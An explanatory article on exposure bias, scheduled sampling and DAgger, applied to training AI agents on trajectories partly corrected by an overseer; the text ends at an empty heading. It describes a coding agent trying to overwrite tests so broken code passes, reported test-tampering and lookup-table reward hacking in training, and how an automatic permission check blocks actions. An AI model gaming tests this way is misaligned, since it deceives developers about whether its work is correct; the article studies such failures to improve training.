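# Exposure bias and overseer interventions: training agents on trajectories partly written by someone else

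## Training on trajectories that two parties wrote

An AI agent works on a task one action at a time, such as reading a file, running a command or moving a robot arm, and sees the result of each action before taking the next. Many agents work under an overseer, a person or a second model that can correct an action, block it, or temporarily act in the agent's place. After any such intervention, the record of the attempt has two authors. Developers train agents on records of attempts, so they have to decide what an agent should learn from an attempt that is only partly its own.

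In imitation learning, a system learns a task by copying an expert. Since the 2010s, researchers in this field have studied what goes wrong when a learner trains in situations that someone else created. They call the problem covariate shift or, for models that write text, exposure bias.

### A coding agent with ten steps

Suppose a company is training an agent to fix bugs, and the bug is a date function that returns the wrong month. The agent has ten steps. In steps 1 to 3 it reads the bug report, opens the source file and runs the tests, two of which fail. At step 4 it writes a command that would overwrite the test file so that the tests expect the wrong month. An overseer stops the command before it runs and replaces it with a correct edit to the date function. In steps 5 to 10 the agent reruns the tests, repairs a second function that relied on the old behaviour, and submits its work,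 which passes the tests.

Real agents do try this. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed one of its own models' training attempts on software tasks and found tampering with tests in 3.69% of them and with the code that runs the evaluation in 8.25%. The team had already hardened the environment against known shortcuts, and about 47% and 41% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall.

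An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks its next action. A trajectory, or rollout, is the full record of an attempt, and a step's prefix is everything in the trajectory before that step. A language-model agent chooses its action based on the whole prefix, so *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's state as the task description plus every earlier action and observation. The overseer wrote only one of the ten steps, but that step is part of the state at every step from 5 to 10. If the log includes the edit but not the attempted overwrite, the agent at step 5 reads a history in which it never tried to cheat.

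### Copying correct work

The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which collects an expert's trajectories and raises the probability of the action the expert took in each situation. For the coding agent, these trajectories would be ten-step repairs made entirely by a better programmer.

Text models have long learned in much the same way. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a technique they named teacher forcing, in which the trainer replaces a network's actual output with the correct value before the network computes its next step. A model learning to write a sentence this way predicts each word from the true preceding words, even where it would have written different ones.

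Once the model is in use, it has to continue from its own words instead of the true ones. Some of its words are wrong, and it has had no practice at continuing from them. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch exposure bias, because the model is "only exposed to the training data distribution, instead of its own predictions". *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the term, applying it to language models that learn from fixed sequences written by a stronger model. Covariate shift is the broader term for any difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets when it acts for itself. For example, a coding agent trained to imitate expert repairs has never seen a history in which someone has just ruined the test file, because experts don't do that. If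 the agent ruins the file at step 4 of 10, it has to take the remaining six steps in situations its training didn't cover.

The early literature probably overrated how much damage the mismatch does. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) distinguished exposure bias, the difference between training and use, from error propagation, the accumulation of mistakes that may follow from it. They fed trained translation models the correct preceding words at test time, so that no earlier mistake could do harm. On English to Chinese, the score for overlap with a reference translation rose by 1.70 points in the first half of the sentence and by 2.64 in the second half, so mistakes do accumulate. But the second half was still worse even with a perfect prefix, and models that wrote their sentences from right to left still did better on the left half.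 Part of what people had blamed on accumulated error came from the structure of the languages.

On-policy data comes from the policy being trained, and off-policy data comes from any other source. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains the trade-off with chess. Off-policy training is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a novice seldom reaches. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach. The novice practices in positions that come up in their own games, but the only feedback is the result.

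The corrected trajectory fits neither description. Steps 1 to 3 are on-policy, and step 4 is off-policy. The agent chose its own actions in steps 5 to 10, but in a situation it would not have reached alone, because it would have overwritten the tests instead.

A common tool for such records is a loss mask, which keeps chosen parts of a trajectory visible as context but does not train the model to produce them. If a developer masked step 4, the agent would learn to continue from the overseer's edit but not to write it. It would also learn nothing directly about what to do at step 4, so it would remain about as inclined to overwrite the tests as before.

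### Learning from the score

Many coding agents also learn by reinforcement learning, which trains on a score and may involve no expert. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs several attempts at the same task and compares their scores (*TRACE*, 2026). An attempt usually receives its score only at the end, 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) in attempts that scored above the group's average, and lowers it for tokens in attempts that scored below. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the scores.

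When an overseer corrects one attempt, the correction can also change what the agent learns from the others. If two of eight attempts pass without help and the other six fail, the average reward is 0.25. Before rescaling, each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If the overseer's correction turns one of the failures into a pass, the average rises to 0.375. The advantage of each unaided pass then drops to 0.625, and the advantage of each of the five remaining failures drops to −0.375.

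GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that one wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In one software-engineering set-up that the survey cites, an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, all of which would share one advantage. Deciding how much each step contributed is the problem of credit assignment. In the ten-step example, a shared positive advantage would reinforce the agent's sound work in steps 5 to 10. It would also reinforce the overseer's edit as if the agent had written it, and whatever reasoning at the end of step 3 was leading up to the overwrite.

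Zhang defines an action's credit by comparing the expected final reward after taking it with the expected final reward after a stated alternative, from the exact same state and under the same conditions afterwards. The credit therefore depends on the alternative. The overseer's edit at step 4 may get a lot of credit compared with doing nothing but none compared with overwriting the tests, because tests rewritten to expect the wrong month would also have passed, and the training run has no other measure of success.

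That blind spot leads to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend. *SpecBench* (2026) explains that when passing tests is the only feedback, a coding agent can write code that passes them without doing what the developer wanted. Some of the agents it covers stored the visible tests in lookup tables and skipped the real implementation.

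Logs are also poor evidence about credit. Zhang proves that a record of text, actions and outcomes can be insufficient to tell even whether an action helped or hurt, if something outside the record influenced the choice of action. Overseers are likely to introduce such an influence. They step in when they see trouble coming, so attempts with interventions may score worse than attempts without them even if every intervention helped.

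### Three questions for any mixed trajectory

Li and colleagues write behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning and several methods in between as versions of one objective. In slightly simplified notation, each round of training looks for the policy π that maximises

```
E[ w(s, a) · log π(a | s) ] − λ·Ω(π)

with s drawn from p, and a drawn from q(· | s)
```

Here s is a state, meaning a complete prefix, and a is the action the policy learns to produce there. The distribution p determines which prefixes appear in training, q supplies the target actions, and the weight w sets how much each state-action pair counts in training. The optional last term keeps the new policy close to an earlier one. Training adjusts π while treating the prefixes, targets and weights as fixed data, so everything an overseer did affects training only through p, q and w.

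The formula therefore suggests what to ask about any scheme that trains on mixed trajectories:

- Who produced the prefixes?
- Whose actions serve as training targets?
- How strongly does training weight each step?

Behaviour cloning trains on the expert's actions in states the expert reached, and weights them equally. A policy-gradient method, such as GRPO, trains on the agent's actions in states the agent reached, and weights them in proportion to the advantage. For the corrected attempt, whose states and actions are used and how the actions are weighted depend on what the developer does with it.

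| Training scheme | Prefixes | Targets | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert | Expert | 1 at every step |
| Policy gradient | Agent | Agent | The advantage |
| Ten-step example, no mask | Agent up to step 4, both parties afterwards | Agent, except the overseer at step 4 | One shared advantage |
| Ten-step example, step 4 masked | Agent up to step 4, both parties afterwards | Agent | Shared advantage, 0 at step 4 |
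| Ten-step example, step 4 only | Agent | Overseer | 1 at step 4, 0 elsewhere |

Without a mask, step 4 is no longer ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy gradient assumes that the agent sampled the action itself. When the overseer supplied the action, the update amounts to behaviour cloning of one step, weighted by the advantage. If the attempt later fails for an unrelated reason, the update pushes the agent away from a good edit.

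The bottom row, which older research has studied most, pairs a state that the learner reached by itself with an action from an expert. This pairing is the idea behind DAgger, the imitation-learning algorithm that Li and colleagues adapted to coding agents.

### Overseers are not quite experts

The older research is relevant to overseers because both cases have the same structure. One party's actions lead to a situation, another party acts in it, and the learner trains on the result. The same formula applies whether the second party is a driving instructor, a stronger model or a safety monitor. However, three assumptions that are easy to make about an expert are doubtful for an overseer.

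Unlike an expert, who shows how to do the task, an overseer may only be able to veto actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automatic check in the company's coding agent that either allows an action or blocks it. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to asking a person for approval. A veto at step 4 would leave q with no target. A developer could give the blocked action a negative weight, or treat the refusal as another observation and let the agent work out what to do next, but either choice gives the agent much less information than a finished edit would.

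Imitation learning also tends to treat the expert's action as correct, but overseers make mistakes and miss things. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Treating the testers' approvals as evidence that the steps were sound would have put most of those dangerous commands into the training data as good examples. Unlike an intervention, the lack of one gives very little information about a step, at least when the reviewers are tired humans.

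The value of this training also depends on whether the overseer will be present when the agent is used. Imitation learning researchers normally assume that the expert leaves after training, and they evaluate the learner alone, but an overseer may stay. If the same overseer will watch the coding agent in use, prefixes that contain corrections are representative of what the agent will encounter, and training on steps 5 to 10 is good preparation. If the overseer will be gone, nobody will stop the overwrite at step 4, and the agent will no longer reach the situation in which it practised the six later steps.

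## Scheduled sampling: mixing the model's own words into its training text

The obvious remedy for exposure bias is to mix some of the model's own words into its training text, as Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues did in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Scheduled sampling improved results on three tasks. But it changes the text the model reads without changing the answer it is trained to give, and this flaw matters to anyone who trains on corrected trajectories.

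### A coin flip for every word

Scheduled sampling keeps the targets of teacher forcing but builds the prefix as it goes. At each position in a training sentence:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, based on the prefix so far.
2. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the true word at that position in the original sentence.
3. A weighted coin flip decides which word joins the prefix. With probability ε it is the true word, and otherwise it is a word the model picks.

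Early in training the model's picks are close to random, so ε starts high and then falls. Bengio and colleagues proposed three schedules, where i is the number of training batches so far and k and c are constants that the developer sets:

```
linear:            ε = max(ε_min, k − c·i)
exponential:       ε = k^i               with k < 1
inverse sigmoid:   ε = k / (k + exp(i/k))   with k ≥ 1
```

With k = 1000, for example, the inverse sigmoid starts at 0.999, reaches 0.5 after about 6,900 batches and drops to 0.04 by batch 10,000.

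The team tested the method on captioning images, parsing sentences into grammatical trees, and labelling short slices of recorded speech. The models were small recurrent networks by today's standards.

| Words in the training prefix | Captions (CIDEr, higher is better) | Parsing (F1, higher is better) | Speech (% of slices wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True words only | 89.5 | 86.54 | 46.0 |
| Scheduled sampling | 92.1 | 88.08 | 34.5 (best schedule) |
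| Model's own words only | 49.7 | Often not valid trees | 35.8 |

Scheduled sampling also helped the team win the 2015 captioning contest on the MSCOCO image collection. Some of the gain came from noise, though. Mixing in random words instead of the model's own still raised the caption score to 90.9, a rise more than half as large as the full improvement. The schedule needed careful tuning. In a reply to reviewers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published, the researchers reported that the caption score climbed from 0.895 to 0.921 as they made the schedule more aggressive, then fell abruptly to 0.896.

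### Huszár's proof with two words

Huszár (2015) proved in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling is inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge on the true distribution of the text even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Two-word sequences are enough to show why.

Let P be the true distribution and Q the model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL[A ‖ B] measures how badly B approximates A, and it is zero only when they are equal. For a fixed ε, the loss is

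```
L =  KL[ P(x1) ‖ Q(x1) ]
   + ε · E over z from P(x1) of  KL[ P(x2 | z) ‖ Q(x2 | z) ]
   + (1 − ε) · E over z from Q(x1) of  KL[ P(x2) ‖ Q(x2 | z) ]
```

The first line scores the first word. The second line covers the cases where the true first word z stays in the prefix, so the model learns the true conditional distribution, P(x2 | z). In the third line, z is a word the model picked, which replaces the original first word in the prefix. The target is still the second word of the original sentence, so whatever z is, the target follows the marginal distribution P(x2), the overall frequency of second words.

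Bengio and colleagues did not pass gradients back through the sampled word, so only the first line trains Q(x1), and its minimum is at Q(x1) = P(x1). Each first word z then turns up equally often as a true word and as a pick, apart from the factors ε and 1 − ε. The model has to give one prediction for both cases. A log loss is lowest when predictions match the frequencies of the targets, so the best prediction is the average:

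```
Q(x2 | z) = ε · P(x2 | z) + (1 − ε) · P(x2)
```

Suppose 60% of the training texts are "Thank you" and 40% are "Good morning". Take 100 training examples with ε at 0.5. In the 50 that keep the true first word, 20 start with "Good", and the target is "morning". In the other 50, the model picks the first word, and 20 of its picks are "Good". Those 20 picks replace the first words of a random mix of texts, so the target is "you" 12 times and "morning" 8 times. Across the 40 cases where the model reads "Good", the target is "morning" 28 times, or 70%.

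| ε | "morning" after "Good" | "you" after "Thank" | Output that is "Good you" or "Thank morning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 80% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 70% | 36% |
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 48% |

At ε = 0, the first word makes no difference to the second. A model that had learned the true distribution would give "you" zero probability after "Good", so it would get an infinite penalty for each of those 12 targets. Huszár argued that for longer texts, the best model under this objective would use its memory only to track its position in the sentence, ignoring the words already there.

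Huszár guessed that the method still won a contest because training stopped long before it reached this optimum. Another reason is that the proof has no input besides the prefix. A captioning model also sees the image, and can rely on it more if it relies on the prefix less. The speech results fit this explanation. The model trained on true labels got 15.0% of slices wrong when it could see the true previous label, but 46.0% when it had to use its own. The model trained only on its own labels scored about the same either way. Bengio and colleagues suspected that it had learned to ignore its earlier labels and rely on the audio.

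Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the prediction by measuring how much each translated word depended on the source sentence and how much on the prefix. They found that scheduled sampling made models rely less on the prefix. On German to English, it raised a Transformer's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 34.08 to 34.65. But it also made the model worse at using correct prefixes. When the researchers supplied them, the conventionally trained model's score rose to 35.96 and the scheduled-sampling model's fell to 29.84.

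Korakakis and Vlachos consider the shift reasonable in translation, because the source sentence is always right and the prefix often isn't. They reduced the damage by penalising changes to the parameters that matter most for correct prefixes. The shift looks worse for a coding agent, which has to learn what is in the files and which tests failed from its prefix, because the task description doesn't include that information.

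### When the label no longer fits

Hal Daumé (2016) explained the cause with an example in *a dagger by any other name*. Suppose the original text is "The little bird flew into the mailbox." The prefix starts with the true word "The", and then the model picks "bird" for the second position. The sensible next word is "flew", but the third word of the original is "bird", so scheduled sampling trains the model to write "The bird bird".

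Scheduled sampling changes p, because the prefixes now contain the model's words, but it still takes the targets from the original text. As a result, a target that was right after "The little" is wrong after "The bird". The averaging in Huszár's proof comes from this mismatch.

Scheduled sampling matches the model's text to the reference by position, but a good translation may put the same words in a different order. Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2019) pointed out this problem in *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation* and let the model estimate which of its own positions each reference word belonged to. Their method raised BLEU by 0.5 to 1.0 points over conventional training on three translation tasks, while ordinary scheduled sampling gained at most 0.4.

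The problem should be milder where the position does determine the right answer. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) still uses scheduled sampling to forecast a simulated reactor accident. It replaces only the latest row of readings with a prediction, at most half the time, and compares the next prediction with the true next state. If the predicted readings are only slightly off, the true next state remains a good target.

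A more thorough fix is to work out the right label for the prefix the model wrote. *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (Sabour, Chan and Norouzi, 2018) did this for speech recognition, where the score was edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or change to reach the correct text. In one example, the correct text is "as he talks his wife" and the model has written "as ee talks whose". Matching by position would make the next target "i", the 18th character of the correct text. The best next character is a space or a "w", because either still allows the smallest possible number of errors. The algorithm finds all such characters exactly, so the model could train entirely on its own prefixes, with no schedule and no true words mixed in. The trained model reached a word error rate of 9.3% on a standard set of *Wall Street Journal* recordings, the best result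 at the time.

This depends on having a score worth optimising. In a comment under Daumé's post, one of the researchers who named exposure bias wrote that the team had tried computing the completions that would score best on BLEU. These were often ungrammatical, and common words such as "the" kept coming up as targets because they raised the score.

### Two repairs that left the labels alone

Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment*, addressed a different weakness of scheduled sampling. If the reference is "The cat purrs" and the model writes "The dog barks", scheduled sampling trains it to write "purrs" after "dog". The real mistake was "dog", but choosing a single word blocks the gradient, so the loss at the third word cannot correct the second. Goyal and colleagues replaced the chosen word with a weighted blend of all words,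 dominated by the most likely one, so that the gradient could pass through. BLEU on German to English rose from 19.11 with conventional training to 20.60, compared with 19.85 for the better of two ordinary scheduled-sampling runs. Xu and colleagues found no such gain with a stronger baseline. The idea is still in use, for instance in *AURAL* (2026), which trains speech language models on their own sampled inputs and passes gradients back through the samples. Passing gradients back improves credit assignment, but the model is still trained to write "purrs" after "dog".

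*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) avoids the bad label by training on true targets only after true prefixes. A second network, the discriminator, learned to classify whether the model's internal activity came from reading real text or from continuing its own, and the model learned to make the two look the same. In a handwriting experiment, models trained on 50-step samples generated 1,000 steps, and volunteers preferred Professor Forcing to teacher forcing in 77% of comparisons. The method made no difference on word-level text or short speech sequences, and it tripled the training time in a character-level text experiment.

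### Corrections pasted into another history

An overseer's correction can go wrong in the same way when it is used as a training target. Suppose the date function returns the wrong month because it counts months from zero, and an overseer fixes it by adding 1 to the result. A developer saves the fix and uses it as the training target in other attempts at the same bug. In one of them, the agent has already added the 1. The saved fix adds it again, just as "The bird bird" repeats a word, and the month is now one too high. If many targets come from other attempts, Huszár's result suggests that the agent will drift towards whichever fix is most common overall, regardless of what it has already done.

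*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a related shortcut, which was to pair a model's wrong answers with correct answers to the same problems and fine-tune on the pairs. This improved self-correction over the base model but did not make second attempts substantially better than first ones. The pairing is less risky than pasting in a code fix, since a complete correct answer is right whatever came before it, but it doesn't show how to get from the particular mistake to the correct answer.

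Edited logs can have the opposite problem, with a good correction followed by steps that don't fit it. Suppose the agent had no overseer, overwrote the test file at step 4, saw the tests pass and submitted its work. Later, a developer replaces step 4 in the log with the correct edit and keeps the remaining steps. That edit would have broken a second function, which the agent would have had to repair. The edited log contains no repair, so it trains the agent to submit broken code. Masking the loss on step 4 would not help, because the bad targets come after it.

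Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, measured this kind of damage in language models. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in the context but kept the original targets. Replacements that a small language model chose to fit the preceding text did more harm than random ones. A fluent replacement can strongly suggest a continuation that doesn't follow. In a second experiment, a model wrote 32 tokens in the middle of a human text before the original text resumed. The first human token after the break was harder to predict after fluent machine text than after random tokens.

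Yuan and colleagues then trained on text in which some tokens had been replaced with plausible alternatives, which served as both context and targets. The positions of the replacements were known. Masking the loss on the replaced tokens undid none of the damage, but marking them as unreliable in the input undid about 40%. For edited logs, this suggests marking the edit where the agent can see it, and masking or discarding any later steps that no longer follow from the edited text.

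A correction that fits its prefix can also teach little if the agent would not have produced that prefix. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial mistakes into worked solutions and trained models to detect and correct them. On small Sudoku puzzles, one model detected 94% of the artificial mistakes but only 8% of those made by a version of itself trained on clean solutions. The labels were correct, so the failure is ordinary covariate shift.

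These objections don't apply to an overseer who responds to the actual state. In the original ten-step example, the overseer wrote the edit for the files as they were at step 4. The edit might still be bad, but it fits the history the agent will see in training. The agent then chose steps 5 to 10 after seeing the edit's real effects, so those steps fit too. Recorded actions can also be safe to reuse if they fit the actual state. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) replays the opening of a teacher's trajectory to reach a particular state, then has the student continue live and trains it on the reward it earns from there. In DAgger, the expert's labels likewise respond to the states the learner actually reaches.

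## DAgger: asking an expert about the states the learner reaches

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets a learner act on its own, then trains it on what an expert would have done in each state it reached. Its inventors designed it to stop small mistakes from multiplying over a long task, and proved that it can. Newer theory shows that plain behaviour cloning often avoids this problem too, so the case for asking an expert is narrower than it was in 2010.

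### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. (This ε is an error rate, unlike the ε in scheduled sampling, which was the probability of keeping the true word.) If the learner met only the expert's states, it would make about Tε mistakes per attempt. But its first mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, where ε doesn't limit how often it errs. In the worst case, it then incurs the full penalty at every remaining step.

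The chance of leaving the expert's path at some point is at most Tε, and leaving it costs at most T. Writing J for the expected total cost and π* for the expert, this gives the bound that Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, introduced:

```
J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε
```

With 50 steps and a 1% error rate, a policy can lose up to 25 extra steps on average, half the task. This worst case requires the errors to be concentrated at the start. Since ε is an average over the 50 steps, a policy could be wrong at the first step in half of all attempts and never wrong at any other step the expert visits, and each attempt that starts wrong could lose all 50 steps. If the policy instead has a 1% chance of going wrong at every step and never recovers, it loses about 10.9 steps on average. If it always recovered immediately, it would lose half a step on average.

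A policy can also have a low error rate despite having learned the wrong thing. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. A human driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a cloned policy can match the driver almost all the time by repeating the previous action. A policy that does this will keep braking once it has braked by mistake.

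### The algorithm

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing data in rounds. In round i, the developer does the following:

1. Combine the expert π* and the current learner π̂ᵢ into a mixture, πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step the expert acts with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner acts.
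2. Run the mixture on the task and record every state it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each state with the action it would take there, whoever actually acted.
4. Add these labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train the next learner on the whole collection.

After the last round, the developer keeps the learner that did best in validation. Usually β starts at 1, which makes the first round ordinary behaviour cloning. It can then shrink by a constant factor each round or drop straight to zero. The guarantee requires the average of β over the rounds to approach zero. Expert help in early rounds can be useful, because a poor learner acting alone fills the data with states that a better one would never visit.

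The coin flip resembles the one in scheduled sampling, but it only decides who acts. The target is always the action the expert would take in the state the agent reached. In the ten-step example, the agent would actually overwrite the test file at step 4. The expert would label step 4 with the correct edit and step 5, probably, with a command that restores the tests. The agent would carry out neither action during that attempt, but it would train on both before the next one.

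### Why the retraining settles down

Each retrained policy reaches new states, and it may perform badly in those too. Ross and colleagues used a result from online learning to show that this cannot continue forever. Online learning is the study of learners that must make a choice in each round before finding out how it will be scored.

In each round i, DAgger chooses a policy πᵢ. The round's loss, ℓᵢ(π), measures how badly a policy π matches the expert on the states that πᵢ reached. The learner's regret is the gap between its average loss and that of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if this gap shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. Retraining on all past data is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point).

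Once β is zero, ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) is the learner's error on its own states, which is the quantity that matters in use. The no-regret property therefore gives

```
average over i of ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ)  ≤  ε_N + γ_N
```

where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on everything collected over N rounds, and γ_N is the regret. At least one of the N learners must be as good as the average. The regret becomes negligible once the number of rounds is roughly proportional to T.

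To turn this error rate into a cost, Ross and colleagues considered attempts that the learner starts and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later gives the learner one more action. If the two agree on that action, the cost stays the same. If they disagree, it rises by at most u, the most that one wrong action can add when the expert continues from there. It takes T such moves to get from an attempt by the expert alone to one by the learner alone, and the two disagree at an average rate of ε in the learner's states, so

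```
J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε
```

| T = 50, ε = 0.01 | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 25 |
| DAgger, u = 1 (a mistake costs one step) | 0.5 |
| DAgger, u = 5 | 2.5 |
| DAgger, u = 50 (a mistake ruins the attempt) | 25 |

The advantage depends on recoverability, the expert's ability to repair a mistake in a few steps. If a coding agent overwrites a test file that is under version control, the expert can restore it in a step or two, but if the agent deletes the only copy of a database, even an expert may be unable to finish the task. As u approaches T, the linear bound becomes quadratic, and labels for the states after the mistake help little.

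The table also favors DAgger by using the same ε throughout. A cloned policy only has to match the expert in the expert's own states, whereas ε_N covers all the messy states that a series of learners reached. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that the bound depends on the loss a learner can achieve in those states and does not guarantee good performance from finite data. Even so, with u = 1, DAgger's error rate could be five times as high and the bound would still be only 2.5. A more serious problem is that the proof assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so it does not directly cover most policies that developers now train.

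### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games and a reading task. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human steered a kart around a floating track that it could fall off at any point. The learner was a linear controller that chose a steering angle five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. With behaviour cloning, more laps of human driving didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger added one lap per round, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. With SMILe, an earlier method that gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of trained policies, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

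In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the effects of future actions, while the learner chose its button presses from features of the screen. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned Mario that ended up pressed against one had no example to follow and often stayed there. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units with DAgger when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions, β, halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the occasional expert action freed Mario in the early rounds, so less of the data showed him stuck. Shrinking β by only 10% a round slowed learning considerably.

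The handwriting task most resembles what text models with exposure bias do, because the program read a word one letter at a time, using its previous guess to help with the next.

| Training method | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Each letter read separately | 82% |
| Previous letter always correct in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger | 85.5% |

Labels took no extra work, because the correct reading of the next image doesn't depend on the program's earlier guesses. This also explains why the gain was small. An earlier mistake affected only one part of the input, and the program could still use the image of the next letter to correct for it.

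### Weighing mistakes by what they cost later

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, so it can reward terrible behaviour. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a learner driving near a cliff. If the learner drives straight off, the expert can only keep going straight, which the learner easily matches, so it might disagree with the expert just once in 50 steps. A cautious driver who makes five harmless steering errors would be scored five times worse.

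Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures the consequences of actions. The learner starts the task, and the algorithm interrupts it at a random step to try an action. The expert then takes over and finishes the task. The total cost from the interruption onwards, known as the cost-to-go, becomes the label for that state and action. The next policy trains on all the labels so far to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. Driving off the cliff now gets a very high cost, because the expert can't undo it.

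AggreVaTe's bound is J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε, in the limit of many rounds and unlimited data. It has no separate factor u because ε measures the expected extra cost of the learner's choices instead of how often they differ from the expert's. The method needs more work from the expert, who has to finish every attempt, and each attempt yields only one training example.

AggreVaTe also makes clear how to assign credit to an action. Zhang's definition of credit requires the same conditions after each alternative action, and in AggreVaTe the expert always finishes the job. The coding agent would get a mild penalty for overwriting the test file if the expert could restore it in one step, and a heavy one if the original were gone. This assumes that the cost measures whether the code is correct, not just whether it passes the tests.

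An expert's cost-to-go can be misleading when the expert is much better than the learner could ever be. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the narrow road without trouble, so AggreVaTe favours the actions that lead there. If no policy available to the learner can stay on that road, the learner eventually falls, even though it could have learned to take the safe road. An overseer who rescues a coding agent can cause the same problem. The final score reflects how promising the situation was for the overseer, and an agent that trains on it may learn to start ambitious rewrites that only the overseer can finish.

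### When cloning is enough

In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that behaviour cloning need not get worse as tasks get longer. Suppose the developer has n complete expert attempts and trains with log loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Let |Π| be the number of policies the learner can choose from, and let R be the largest total reward that an attempt can earn. Leaving out constant factors, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

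```
deterministic expert:   R · log|Π| / n
stochastic expert:      R · √( log|Π| / n )      for large n
```

Neither bound contains T, the number of steps in the task. If log|Π| is 100, n is 10,000 and the task is pass or fail (R = 1), the bound for a deterministic expert limits the learner's shortfall to about one percentage point of success, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. For a stochastic expert, which sometimes chooses different actions in the same state, the limit is about ten points. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall also did not grow with the length of the task.

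This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound, which treats the per-step error ε as given. A longer demonstration also contains more labelled steps, and the log loss summed over those steps is the negative log-probability of the whole demonstration. Minimising it therefore means finding the policy most likely to have produced the expert's complete attempts, so the analysis can bound the error over whole trajectories directly. The results also scale cost differently. Ross and Bagnell let the total cost grow to T, whereas a coding task that either passes or fails has R = 1 at any length.

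The result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy (realisability) and log|Π| does not grow with T. The second condition is plausible if one network chooses the action at every step, but not if each step has a separate policy. The loss also matters. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that log loss works better on long tasks than squared error or simple error counts, even when the expert is realisable.

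Under these conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on cloning in the worst case when methods are compared by the number of attempts the expert labels. Experiments support this well. Spencer and colleagues had already found that plain cloning did very well on the standard imitation benchmarks of the time, which they considered too easy to show compounding errors. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) deliberately made realisable experts by improving a language model with reinforcement learning and then using it to teach the original version. On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, training on the expert's written solutions was enough to match the expert. Having the student write its own solutions for the expert to score did not further improve accuracy or speed.

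### Where asking still pays

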